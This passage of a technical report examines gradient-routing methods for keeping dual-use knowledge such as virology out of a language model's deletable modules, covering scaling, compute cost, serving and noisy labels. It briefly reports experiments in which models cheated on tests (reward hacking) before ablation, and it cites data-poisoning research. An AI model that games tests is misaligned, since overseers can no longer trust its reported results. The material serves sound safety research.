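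### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The strongest evidence on scale comes from Roland and colleagues, who trained a baseline, a GRAM model, a filtered model and a model with adapters at each of seven sizes. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to make the best use of a given amount of compute. The target domains together always came to 1% of the general data. The adapter model followed almost the same curve as the GRAM and filtered models.

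The table includes approximate training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. A standard estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, which Shilov and colleagues also use.

| Parameters | General tokens | Tokens per target domain | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 2.4 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 5 million | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
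| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 10 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 20 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 40 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 100 million | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 250 million | 3 × 10²¹ | 1 |

As the models grew, the ratio fell on removed domains but not on general text or virology, the one domain kept in this comparison. GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size. Its virology score at 5 billion parameters was off the trend, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they accumulated gradients.

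They offer a tentative explanation for the widening gap. A small model mostly learns general language, which it can learn from any text, so training on virology papers gives the small baseline little advantage over a model that wasn't trained on them. A large model has already learned general language, so more of its further improvement on virology papers has to come from learning virology, which the filtered model is never trained on. The table makes this plausible. The baseline was trained on 2.4 million tokens per domain at 50 million parameters, perhaps a few hundred papers' worth, and on a hundred times as much at 5 billion.

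This explanation is about filtering, so the widening gap mainly supports filtering. The evidence for localization is that GRAM's curve stays close to the filtered model's. If the core absorbed more of the target knowledge as models grew, the ablated GRAM model would begin to outperform the filtered model on removed domains, but it doesn't at sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

### A falling ratio with rising knowledge

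In the blog post on GRAM, Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. The ratio only measures how far a model trails a baseline, and the baseline improves as models grow.

The worked example shows how this can happen. If the baseline trained for 100,000 steps instead of 10,000 on the same curve, its final loss would drop to about 1.863. If the ablated model still trailed it by 0.024, the ablated model's loss on virology would fall from 1.95 to 1.887. It would then match the baseline at about 34,000 steps, up from 5,620. Its ratio would fall from 0.56 to about 0.34, which looks like much better removal, even though the model had become better at virology.

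The example also shows that a constant gap in loss can produce a falling ratio because the baseline's curve flattens. This could explain some of the decline in GRAM's experiments. The steady ratios on general text don't rule this out, since a model that nearly matches the baseline has almost no gap for the flattening to magnify. Raw losses at each size would show how much of the decline comes from flattening and how much from specialist knowledge that the ablated model lacks. The comparison between GRAM and filtering is more reliable, because both are measured against the same baseline curve.

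A company can use the ratio to choose between GRAM and filtering, but to decide whether the public version is safe to release, it has to know whether that version can help someone make a pathogen, regardless of what the baseline can do. If the danger starts at some fixed level of skill, a large enough model could reach that level with every module deleted, even if the ratio kept falling as models grew.

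### How solid the trend is

The two largest model sizes matter most for any extrapolation to larger models, but Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at each of them. The sizes with three seeds cover about a 270-fold range of compute, compared with 10,000-fold for the whole series. A small gap opening between GRAM and filtering at the largest sizes would be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

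The learning rate and batch size were tuned only on models of 50 to 400 million parameters and set by fitted formulas for larger ones. At 5 billion parameters, the batch-size formula gives about 2,750 sequences, compared with about 2,000 from an earlier published formula. All methods used the same settings, so a poor choice would probably hurt them all, though not necessarily by the same amount.

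The change in gradient accumulation at 5 billion parameters probably didn't create the downward trend. In a single-seed check at 200 million parameters, the same change greatly raised GRAM's score on kept domains but moved its score on removed domains only from 0.70 to 0.69.

More importantly, the comparison across sizes covers only one of the sixteen profiles, the one that keeps virology and removes cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. (The blog post describes virology as the removed domain, but in the paper it is kept.) The evidence that virology can be removed comes mainly from the 800-million-parameter experiment.

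Average loss may also be a poor measure of what was removed, because most words in a virology paper are ordinary English and the average mixes them with the few that carry the dangerous content. Shilov and colleagues looked at individual tokens in their Wikipedia model and found that removal had raised the loss broadly across biology text, so it is unlikely that a handful of extreme values produced their result. But their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, so they couldn't check whether a higher loss meant fewer right answers.

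Ghosal and colleagues did make a check of this kind, with a different method and at a single model size. In their Harry Potter experiment, the model matched one that had never trained on the books, both in loss and on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. So loss and factual recall can change together. But recalling a character's name is very different from troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, where a model can combine many half-remembered facts with general reasoning. No localization experiment has tested anything like that across model sizes.

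### Differences from a frontier run

The scaling series kept the target data at 1% of the general data, a ratio that would be hard to maintain in much larger runs. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use a model of about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. To keep each target domain at 0.25%, the developer would need about 100 billion tokens on virology. At 10,000 tokens per paper, that is ten million papers, probably far more than exist.

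As a real frontier corpus grows, specialist text would make up a shrinking share of it, or the developer would repeat that text. Roland and colleagues attribute the widening gap between baseline and filtered models to the baseline training on more and more specialist text. If the supply runs out, the gap may widen more slowly or stop widening. The module would also learn from a smaller share of the training text, which seemed to weaken isolation in the test with twenty story topics.

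Repetition has been studied more than the other alternative. Ghosal and colleagues trained on Wikipedia for seven passes, about 32 billion tokens in total, and their method, NULLs, still came close to retraining without the removed article. But NULLs depends on interference from other text to keep facts out of the backbone, while GRAM relies partly on blocked gradients, so results from one may not carry over to the other. GRAM's scaling runs used a single pass through their data.

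Frontier developers also often train on many more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. It isn't clear whether this would strengthen or weaken GRAM's isolation. A longer run gives the core more chances to learn from target batches, since at 800 million parameters GRAM let half of them update the core. But it also gives the module more time to specialize and leaves less error for the core to correct.

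GRAM and SGTM have so far used dense transformers, in which every general parameter works on every token, whereas many large commercial models are mixtures of experts. In those models, a virology module would sit beside experts that already specialize on their own. These experts might make isolation easier by leaving less for the module to do, or harder if some of them learn virology without being labeled as virology experts. Shilov and colleagues list not testing mixtures of experts as a limitation of their work. The 800-million-parameter GRAM models also handled at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

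### The distance still to cover

GRAM's largest run used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Public estimates for the largest training runs reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 170,000 times as much, and the newest frontier models may well have used more. A forecast for a frontier model would therefore have to extrapolate a little over five orders of magnitude beyond the GRAM series, which itself spans four.

Researchers have since applied gradient routing to larger models, but only after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report experiments at 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to their knowledge the largest with the technique, and give the previous maximum as 5 billion. They added two small sets of units to each MLP of a finished model, froze the original parameters, and routed examples of cheating on tests into the set they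 would later remove. Before ablation, the 8-billion-parameter model cheated in one particular way on up to 38% of its attempts at an arithmetic game. After ablation, its rate of cheating of any kind, averaged over eight seeds, was close to zero. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. After ablation, it didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when prompted to, but this result comes from a single training run.

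These results suggest that routing works mechanically in bigger networks. They don't test the premise about pretraining, because everything the models had already learned stayed in the frozen parameters, and the new units only had to learn a behavior from a short round of further training. In pretraining, the general parameters and the module form at the same time, and the developer needs to separate a whole body of knowledge. The largest published test of that problem still appears to be at 5 billion parameters.

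Even over an extrapolation this long, a slow drift would do little harm. Suppose GRAM's ratio on removed domains rises by 0.01 relative to filtering with every tenfold increase in compute. The total rise would be 0.04 over the range tested, which is small enough to miss with one seed at the largest scale tested, and about 0.09 by frontier scale. Most developers who were satisfied with filtering could probably accept that.

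A break in the trend would be more serious, and a smooth curve at small sizes can't rule one out. One plausible cause is that larger models learn more from each example, which is why Shilov and colleagues worry about the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. GRAM deliberately lets the core learn from a good part of the target data. That has been harmless up to 5 billion parameters, but a much larger core might gain a working knowledge of virology from the same share. The developer could respond by blocking more of the updates, though on Simple Stories this made the model worse at everything it was supposed to keep.

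The existing results give good reason to expect that a GRAM model trained with ten times the compute would track filtering about as closely as the 5-billion-parameter model does, provided the data mixture stays similar. They don't support any particular ratio for a frontier model, and certainly not a judgment that its public version would be safe. A test with 30 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens would need three runs (a baseline, a GRAM model and a filtered model) of about 10²³ FLOP each. Each run would use about 36 times the compute of GRAM's largest run so far, but 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still be nearly 5,000 times more.

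## What localization costs in compute, parameters and engineering

Even if isolation holds at frontier scale, localization still takes extra computation during training, extra parameters to store and run, and new training software. Roland and colleagues report a fivefold saving, but only in training computation.

### Training on a fixed budget

A GRAM model does more arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with the same core whenever one of its modules is running. If both trained on the same amount of text, the GRAM model would have used more compute and the comparison would flatter it. Roland and colleagues therefore fix the compute budget and shorten GRAM's training to fit. They take compute as proportional to tokens times active parameters, meaning the parameters that run on a given token:

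GRAM compute = core-only tokens × core parameters + module tokens × (core parameters + module parameters)

Module tokens are those on which a module runs alongside the core, including tokens in the general batches that switch on a random module. Training length is then multiplied by λ, the baseline's compute divided by GRAM's.

In the 800-million-parameter model, one module has 49 million parameters, about 6% of the model. With the settings used there, some module runs on every target batch and on a fifth of the general batches, or roughly 23% of all tokens. The extra arithmetic is 23% of 6%, so training has to be about 1.4% shorter to use the same total compute.

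Oversampling caused a larger cut in general text. The training software drew target text three or four times as often as its share of the corpus would imply, which raised target batches from 1% of training to about 3% and displaced another 2.3% of the general text. Together, the two cuts reduced the GRAM model's general text by about 3.6% relative to the baseline.

GRAM's drop in performance is about the same size. Averaged over five profiles, its compute ratio on general text was 0.959, meaning the baseline reached the same loss with 4.1% of its run left. Most of the penalty may therefore come from seeing less general text, and very little from blocking gradients. This is only a consistency check, because the 90% interval around 0.959 is ±0.042, which is wide enough to include no penalty or one twice as large. Roland and colleagues now believe that GRAM doesn't need the oversampling, and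 if they are right, the penalty should shrink.

Figures that Roland and colleagues give for each model size show no sign that it grows with scale. These are ratios on general text for the profile that keeps virology:

| Parameters | GRAM | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| 100 million | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| 200 million | 0.900 | 0.912 |
| 400 million | 0.913 | 0.937 |
| 800 million | 0.960 | 0.991 |
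| 2 billion | 0.943 | 0.969 |
| 5 billion | 0.957 | 0.977 |

The rows for models below 5 billion parameters probably understate how well both methods perform, because only the baseline used the better way of summing gradients at those sizes. At 5 billion parameters, all the models used it, and GRAM trailed the baseline by about 4% while filtering trailed it by 2%, with one run each.

### What the earlier methods cost

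Earlier forms of gradient routing used compute far less efficiently than SGTM. When Shilov and colleagues applied Cloud and colleagues' version to Wikipedia, the finished model was about as good as a filtered model 20% of the way through its training. An ordinary model could have matched SGTM's loss on general knowledge with 5% less compute than the baseline used (6% in some parts of the paper). SGTM did worse on the bilingual stories, where, with 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its English was roughly as good as a filtered model's after 80% of training.

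The filtered models in the Wikipedia experiment had negative penalties on general knowledge, of −10% when the filter removed biology and −15% when it also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of steps, so text on other subjects replaced whatever the filter removed. SGTM's 5% penalty is therefore 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the filtered models' penalties.

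That 10% gain is surprisingly large, though, because biology was only 3.7% of the tokens, and removing it makes room for about 4% more text on everything else. A small model may also have more capacity for other subjects when it doesn't have to store biology. Or the curve that converts loss into compute may be off by several percentage points, in which case SGTM's 5% could be off by as much.

GRAM's dual-use domains amounted to only 1% of the general text, so filtering them out freed almost no compute. A developer who chose localization over filtering would give up more compute when confining all of biology than when confining only virology, because filtering out biology would remove more data.

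### How many profiles pay for it

The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model would have needed a run about 4.5% longer, or about 1.05 runs in total, to match the baseline on general text, assuming its loss falls along the same curve. That total stays the same however many profiles the developer offers, whereas filtering requires a separate run for each profile.

| Profiles offered | Filtered models | One localized model | Filtering cost ÷ localization cost |
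|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 run | 1.05 runs | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 runs | 1.05 runs | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 runs | 1.05 runs | 4.8 |
| 16 | 16 runs | 1.05 runs | 15.2 |

For a single profile, filtering takes slightly less compute than localization and is much simpler. Localization takes less compute as soon as the developer wants two profiles, even with a compute penalty of 50%. So the compute premise depends much more on how many profiles customers would use than on whether the penalty is 2% or 6%. There may be no market, for example, for a model with knowledge of nuclear physics and Lisp but not virology.

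The comparison also assumes the alternative is retraining from scratch. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, low-rank adapters trained on top of one filtered model used the same total training compute as GRAM, so gradient routing isn't the only way to save compute.

The model must also be useful with the capability switched on, and standard SGTM does not achieve this. Before ablation, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, a penalty of 85%. A biology laboratory would want a different model, so the developer would again need two training runs. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by enlarging the removable part and letting biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' down-projections. After ablation, that model had an 88% penalty on biology, somewhat less than the 95% from filtering. They present this as an early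 finding, and the best settings for such a pair of models are still unknown.

GRAM was designed for both uses, and at 800 million parameters its kept domains averaged 0.965. The oversampling that weakened its performance on general text contributed to that average.

### Storing and serving the modules

Each GRAM module is a tenth as wide as the core MLP, so four of them add 40% to the MLP layers. In the 800-million-parameter model, the MLPs hold about 60% of the parameters, so the modules enlarge the model by roughly a quarter, to just under 1 billion. Five filtered models of the original size would total 4 billion parameters. In a 5-billion-parameter model, the four modules add 1.4 billion.

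Dormant modules take up memory but require no computation, so a member of the public whose profile has no modules gets a model exactly as fast as an ordinary one. Compared with that ordinary model, a virology laboratory's profile uses about 6% more computation per token, and a profile with all four modules on uses about 25% more.

A customer with full access also gets a slightly worse general model. Roland and colleagues found that turning on all four modules instead of only the virology module lowered the ratio from 0.960 to 0.902 on general text and from 0.985 to 0.948 on virology. With three seeds, neither drop is certain, but a drop on general text wouldn't be surprising, since labeled training never ran more than one module at a time. In the same test, the ratio for adapters fell much further on general text, from 0.948 to 0.761.

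Memory use grows if the developer wants many narrow modules. Twenty modules of the same width would more than double the size of the 800-million-parameter model, though they may not need to be that wide. In an experiment with missing labels, Roland and colleagues used modules only 1.25% as wide as the baseline's MLP and trimmed the core to 95%, which kept the total width the same as an ordinary model's. They say this setting needed the change to perform well, so it isn't a general method for making modules smaller.

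Switching modules for each user would complicate serving. Servers normally process many users' requests together, because reading the parameters from memory takes much of the time and one read can serve the whole group. With per-user switching, some requests in a group would need the virology module and others would have to avoid it. The server could run the module on every request and multiply its output by each user's switch, which wastes computation, or run it only on the authorized requests, which takes more careful scheduling. Engineers have dealt with a similar problem for adapters, and Roland and colleagues cite a system built to serve thousands of them on one shared model.

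Caching would also become less efficient. Servers save intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a chatbot's standing instructions. An active module changes the results in all later layers, so each profile would need its own saved copy.

Shared servers would also keep the virology parameters in the memory of machines that serve the public, where a software error could switch them on for the wrong user. It would be safer to delete the modules from the public machines and run a separate service for vetted laboratories, but a service with few customers sits idle much of the time. Roland and colleagues make the same objection to fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each profile. Physical separation would keep GRAM's saving in training but lose a good part of its saving in serving.

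### Sorting batches and summing gradients

Ordinary pretraining software can mix text of every kind in a batch, but GRAM requires the domain of each batch to be known before the batch runs. The developer therefore has to label the data and rebuild the data pipeline so that virology text is batched with other virology text. Routing can also be done on units smaller than a batch. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on methods of this kind, leaves open whether it is best to route single tokens, parts of a sequence or whole sequences. Cloud and colleagues routed word by word in their stories experiment, which allows mixed batches but needs a mask for every position.

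The modules' separate optimizers also take up memory. AdamW stores two running averages for every parameter, so a model with a quarter more parameters needs about a quarter more memory for these averages, even though most of its modules are idle at any moment.

Gradient accumulation was the most troublesome part. A large batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients in a buffer, and updates the parameters once at the end. For the 800-million-parameter models, each update used 672 sequences, with eight GPUs each processing seven micro-batches of 12.

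The simplest way to implement GRAM is to give every micro-batch in an update the same label. The software can then select whether to change the core, a module or both once per update. But this spreads the virology data unevenly, with one update made up entirely of virology papers and a hundred or more that contain none.

Mixing labels within an update keeps the text in its proper proportions but also mixes the gradients. For example, an update might contain two general micro-batches and one virology micro-batch that should not change the core. If their gradients for a core weight are −4, −3 and −8, the buffer holds the sum, −15. The correct total is −7, from the two general micro-batches, but it can't be recovered from that sum.

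Roland and colleagues consider this kind of leak into the core fairly harmless, since half of the virology batches update the core by design. They worry more about general text leaking into a module. Virology makes up 0.25% of the corpus, so before oversampling it supplies fewer than two of the 672 sequences in an average update, and stray gradients from general text can easily outweigh the gradients from virology.

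Their fix freezes parts of the network separately for each micro-batch. A frozen part still runs and produces the same output, and the error passes back through it to earlier layers. But the software treats its parameters as constants, so that micro-batch adds nothing to their buffer. In the example, the buffer for the core weight would hold −7.

The comparison of the two arrangements used models with 200 million parameters, no oversampling and one seed. The table gives compute ratios relative to the baseline trained with mixed labels, so the baseline's ratio is 1.

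| Model | Labels within an update | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All the same | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| Baseline | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM | All the same | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM | Mixed, with freezing | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| Adapters | All the same | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Adapters | Mixed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

GRAM's score on kept domains rose from 0.75 under the simple arrangement to 1.11. That difference is far larger than any between GRAM and filtering on those domains in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues attribute the lower score to general text diluting the modules' gradients. They suspect the cause is the general batches with a random module switched on, but haven't confirmed this.

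The baseline has no modules whose gradients could be diluted, yet it still fell to 0.76, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. Training on each domain in lumps must do considerable harm by itself, perhaps because the many updates on other text partly undo what the model has just learned.

The effectiveness of removal barely changed. On this evidence, getting the accumulation wrong makes the virology module less useful without making the public version more dangerous. But the mistake would be easy to miss, because GRAM's general performance dropped only to 0.94.

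### The odd result at 5 billion parameters

The same software change produced the strangest result in the GRAM experiments, a virology ratio of 1.506 for the 5-billion-parameter model with its virology module on. The model performed as if it had trained on virology for about 50% longer than the baseline. The ratio was only 1.018 for the 2-billion-parameter model with the module on, and 1.006 for the 5-billion-parameter filtered model.

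Roland and colleagues attribute the jump to an oversampling setting they left unchanged. Up to 2 billion parameters, they used the simple arrangement for GRAM, which weakened the modules, and they compensated by oversampling target text three or four times. At 5 billion, they switched to mixed labels with freezing, which made the oversampling unnecessary, but they kept it. They now think that sampling each domain in its natural proportion would bring GRAM close to filtering, and they expect it to improve GRAM's general performance very slightly.

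The explanation is plausible, because the 200-million-parameter test shows an effect in the same direction without any oversampling. But nobody has published the corrected run at 5 billion, so the estimate for that size is still a guess. The high score doesn't mean that GRAM learns virology better than an ordinary model. The more useful finding is that removal still worked about as well as filtering, even though the mistake exposed the core to several times more target text than necessary. At 5 billion parameters, the ratio on removed domains was 0.420 for GRAM and 0.419 for filtering.

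The harm from the simple arrangement grows with the number of micro-batches per update, which tends to be highest for the largest models. A problem that is mild at 800 million parameters can therefore become serious at frontier scale, where a developer can afford only one run.

### Larger clusters and mixtures of experts

The published setup for the 800-million-parameter models uses about the simplest form of distributed training. Each of the eight GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the GPUs pool their gradients before each update. A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so developers split its layers, and often individual matrices, across many GPUs.

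GRAM's modules would complicate pooling gradients across GPUs. The software that does this is usually built to receive a gradient for every parameter from every GPU, but only a few GPUs may have processed virology data since the last update. A GPU that runs a module also does about 6% more arithmetic than one that doesn't, and the others have to wait for it. These problems look solvable, but Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't tested GRAM in a production training pipeline, so nobody yet knows how much they would slow training. The FLOP accounting doesn't count the time GPUs spend idle.

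An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues called GRAM a gradient-routed mixture of experts and reported models of up to 2 billion parameters. GRAM as published has no learned router, so the earlier name isn't evidence that it works in the mixture-of-experts models that companies deploy.

A mixture-of-experts model might suit GRAM well in one respect. It already spreads its experts over many GPUs and routes tokens to them, so a virology module could be one more expert, chosen by label. But developers try to balance the number of tokens each expert receives, and the module would receive every token in an all-virology batch and none in most others.

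Module size would also need rethinking. If a mixture-of-experts model runs only 5% of its expert parameters on each token, a module with a tenth as many parameters as all the experts together would triple the MLP arithmetic for anyone who used it. The developer would have to make the module much smaller or split it into experts of its own, and no GRAM experiment shows how well either would work.

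Roland and colleagues think frontier developers may avoid GRAM because of this complexity. That would be reasonable, since a fault in the training software can damage the model for every customer, while the modules benefit only the few who need a restricted subject. However, the developer pays for most of the engineering once and can reuse it for later models, whereas it would have to pay the full cost of separate filtered runs each time.

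### After pretraining

Post-training usually combines instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own attempts, scored by people or software. Roland and colleagues think these stages could either strengthen or erode the separation between core and modules, and they list instruction tuning a GRAM model as future research. No such test appears to have been published since. Ward and colleagues did route gradients during reinforcement learning, but they froze all the original parameters, so their results don't show whether modules formed in pretraining would survive reinforcement learning.

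The plan that uses the fewest resources is to post-train the complete model once, with every module on, and delete modules afterwards. But the core could come to depend on the modules, as happened in a model trained on children's stories when one module was always active during training. Sample answers about virology would also teach the core some virology, unless the developer labeled and routed those examples too.

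Post-training with the modules off has the opposite weakness, because it changes the core but not the modules. Story modules that had never run on general text lowered general performance when switched on. A laboratory that switches on a virology module might likewise get an assistant that knows virology but follows instructions badly.

Switching modules on and off at random, as GRAM does in pretraining, might avoid both problems. This would be harder during reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training text and the developer would have to label it as it appears. Skills that a model first learns at this stage are another difficulty, because they may not belong to any one subject.

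The safest way to produce the public version is to delete the modules first and then post-train what is left, as if it were a filtered model. Post-training could then restore virology knowledge only through its own examples. But every profile would need its own post-training, which would shrink the saving. If post-training takes 20% as much compute as pretraining, five filtered models take as much compute as 6 pretraining runs and five localized profiles take 1.05 + 5 × 0.2, or 2.05, so localization cuts compute about threefold instead of fivefold. If post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, the totals are 10 and 6.05, and localization saves only about 40%. The economic case for a frontier developer may therefore depend less on the 5% penalty than on whether one round of post-training can serve every profile.

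## Whether the training data can be labeled well enough

Localization and data filtering both need labeled data. The training software can send the updates from a virology paper to the virology module only if the paper is labeled as virology. People can't read a whole frontier corpus, so a classifier has to label it, and classifiers make mistakes. The main argument for localization over filtering is that these mistakes should do less harm.

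### Two kinds of error

A classifier can mislabel target text as general (a false negative) or general text as target (a false positive). Its recall is the share of target text it labels correctly, and its precision is the share of text it labels as target that is target text.

Suppose virology makes up 0.25% of a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, the same share as in GRAM's larger experiments, and the classifier has 95% recall and wrongly marks 1% of general text as virology.

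| | Marked as virology | Marked as general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.375 billion | 0.125 billion | 2.5 billion |
| General text | 9.975 billion | 987.525 billion | 997.5 billion |
| Total | 12.35 billion | 987.65 billion | 1,000 billion |

The classifier's precision is only 19%, because there is so much general text that 1% of it is more than all the virology. It also misses 125 million tokens of virology, about three times as much virology as GRAM's 800-million-parameter model was trained on.

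A filter would delete everything in the first column. The 10 billion tokens of general text would be a small loss in volume, but the mislabeled text would probably cluster in subjects close to virology. If all of it were biomedical, and biomedical text made up 3% of the corpus, the filter would delete a third of the biomedical text, and every customer would get a model trained without it. Localization would send that text to the module instead, so a vetted laboratory would still benefit from it. But four fifths of the module's training text would then have little to do with virology, and general text seems to dilute what a module learns.

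The developer can lower the classifier's threshold so that it misses less. At 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%, it would miss 25 million tokens but wrongly mark 50 billion. Shilov and colleagues cite a real classifier for hazardous biology with 98% recall and 44% precision. Filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data.

A developer using localization could also raise the threshold to mark only the clearest cases. With 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.02%, 88% of the marked text would be virology, but a billion tokens of virology would stay unmarked. Filtering would fail with that much virology left in the data, but localization might still work if most of what the model learned from the unmarked text ended up in the module.

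### Absorption

This is the absorption effect. Cloud and colleagues propose that it occurs because training on labeled text creates features in the removable parameters that are useful for the subject as a whole. These features also help predict related unlabeled text, which lowers the error on it. With less error to correct, training pushes the general parameters less strongly to learn the same features.

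The two-unit layer from the earlier worked example shows the effect. Its core unit has weights *a* and *b*, its virology unit has weight *c*, and the right answer is 4 on general text and 9 on virology. Suppose plentiful general text has already brought *a* to 4 and keeps it there, so *b* and *c* must supply the other 5 on virology. A labeled virology paper changes only *c*, while an unlabeled one changes *b* and *c* equally.

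If half of the papers are unlabeled, and labeled and unlabeled papers are evenly mixed, every paper updates *c* but only every other paper updates *b*. So *c* grows twice as fast, and learning stops when *c* is about 3.3 and *b* is about 1.7. Ablation leaves a prediction of 5.7 on virology. If a data filter missed the same half, a layer trained on the filtered data would keep learning from the missed papers until it predicted 9, the same as it would without filtering.

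The order of the papers also matters. If all the labeled papers came first, *c* would reach 5, leaving no error to correct when training on the unlabeled ones. If the labeled papers came last, *b* and *c* would already have reached 2.5 each.

Real networks may absorb more than this, because specialized units respond more strongly to their own subject. The gradient for a hidden unit's outgoing weight is the error times the unit's value. If a virology unit has a value of 2 on an unlabeled paper and a core unit has a value of 0.1, the virology unit's outgoing weight gets a gradient 20 times as large. Each update then strengthens the specialization.

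Shilov and colleagues looked for this pattern in an SGTM model trained on the bilingual stories with perfect labels. They fed it test stories without masking and measured the gradient each group of parameters received, relative to the group's size. Spanish stories mainly affected the removable parameters, which received much weaker gradients from English. The general parameters received only slightly stronger gradients from English than from Spanish.

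That last result is hard to reconcile with the small amount of Spanish that the general parameters seem to learn. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, and leave the question to later work. They also measured a finished model, whereas absorption has to begin early, before the module has had much time to specialize. Roland and colleagues likewise attribute GRAM's results with missing labels to absorption, but say they don't know whether direct investigation would support that explanation.

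DEMix provides some indirect support for the mechanism Cloud and colleagues propose. If they are right, DEMix shouldn't show absorption, because it never runs a specialized expert on unlabeled text, and it didn't show absorption in their experiments.

### Forest stories with missing labels

Those experiments used the 28-million-parameter model and children's stories from the main test of Expand, Route, Ablate. Cloud and colleagues counted a story as target text if it contained "forest", "tree", "woodland" or one of their plurals. They then hid the labels of a random part of these stories and treated that part as general text. The validation stories kept their correct labels. They trained at least five models for each setting.

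Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did whenever any labels were missing, both immediately and after retraining the model on 64 of those stories. With complete labels, filtering had the highest loss after retraining.

DEMix failed as soon as some labels were missing. Deleting its forest expert improved its predictions on forest stories. The forest expert had trained only on the labeled forest stories, while the general expert had trained on the unlabeled ones and on a much larger collection of other stories.

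Expand, Route, Ablate also made the model worse at general stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. A generally weaker model has a higher loss on forest stories too, so part of the apparent removal may be due to this general damage. With complete labels, the method seemed to resist retraining better than RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method, but the advantage disappeared once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage.

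### SGTM with noisy labels

Shilov and colleagues ran a similar test with SGTM on the English and Spanish stories, using a 64-million-parameter model. When they left a random 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) unlabeled, SGTM's final loss on Spanish was almost as high as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A filter that missed the same 1% was noticeably worse at keeping the model from learning Spanish. SGTM's removal weakened only slightly when up to 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled.

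Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens in this corpus, so even with 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the removable parameters had more than 570 million labeled tokens to learn from. A module for a dangerous subject would have a far smaller share of the corpus to learn from.

They also varied both kinds of error, so the classifier missed some Spanish and marked some English as Spanish. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did at almost every combination, with the largest advantage when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. When the classifier caught all of it, filtering did just as well. SGTM usually had a higher loss on English, and the gap was largest when the classifier was good. So a developer with a very good classifier would have little reason to choose SGTM for a single public model.

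The sweep made the task easier for SGTM in one way, because 10% of the English kept a correct general label at every error rate. This text trains the network to work without its removable parameters. In practice, a developer would have to use a classifier to find a similarly clean set. That is probably feasible, since the developer could select only text that the classifier labels with very high confidence.

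Shilov and colleagues expect localization's advantage over filtering to grow with scale. They cite research on data poisoning, where attackers plant documents in a training corpus to change a model's behavior. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. If virology papers missed by a filter worked the same way, the filter would need a lower error rate on a larger corpus to give the same protection. But the comparison is loose, because a planted document is written to teach one narrow behavior, while a model has to learn virology from many documents.

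### Biology on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment comes closer to real conditions, because the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues labeled each article with only its highest-scoring topic. An article on antibiotic resistance might therefore be labeled as medicine and not biology, even though much of it is biology.

The paper compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles marked as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. In the table, the compute penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

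| Compute penalty on | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Related subjects | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness to label noise, since the SGTM model trained on the medical and chemical articles but apparently learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. They got similar results with military history and warfare as the target.

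A developer might still prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects. The claim that SGTM offers the better trade-off comes from comparing models at equal loss on the subjects to be kept. The weakly filtered model reaches SGTM's loss on related subjects before training ends, and at that point it is better at biology than the SGTM model. This is a fair way to compare how selective the methods are, but a developer would release the fully trained model. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might look practical in this experiment, but doubt that this would hold for frontier models, which could learn from the few examples a filter misses.

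The same classifier labeled the training and test articles, so the biology test set contains only the kind of article that the classifier recognizes. If SGTM leaked knowledge from the kinds of biology article that the classifier tends to miss, the test might not have shown it.

### Half the labels missing in GRAM

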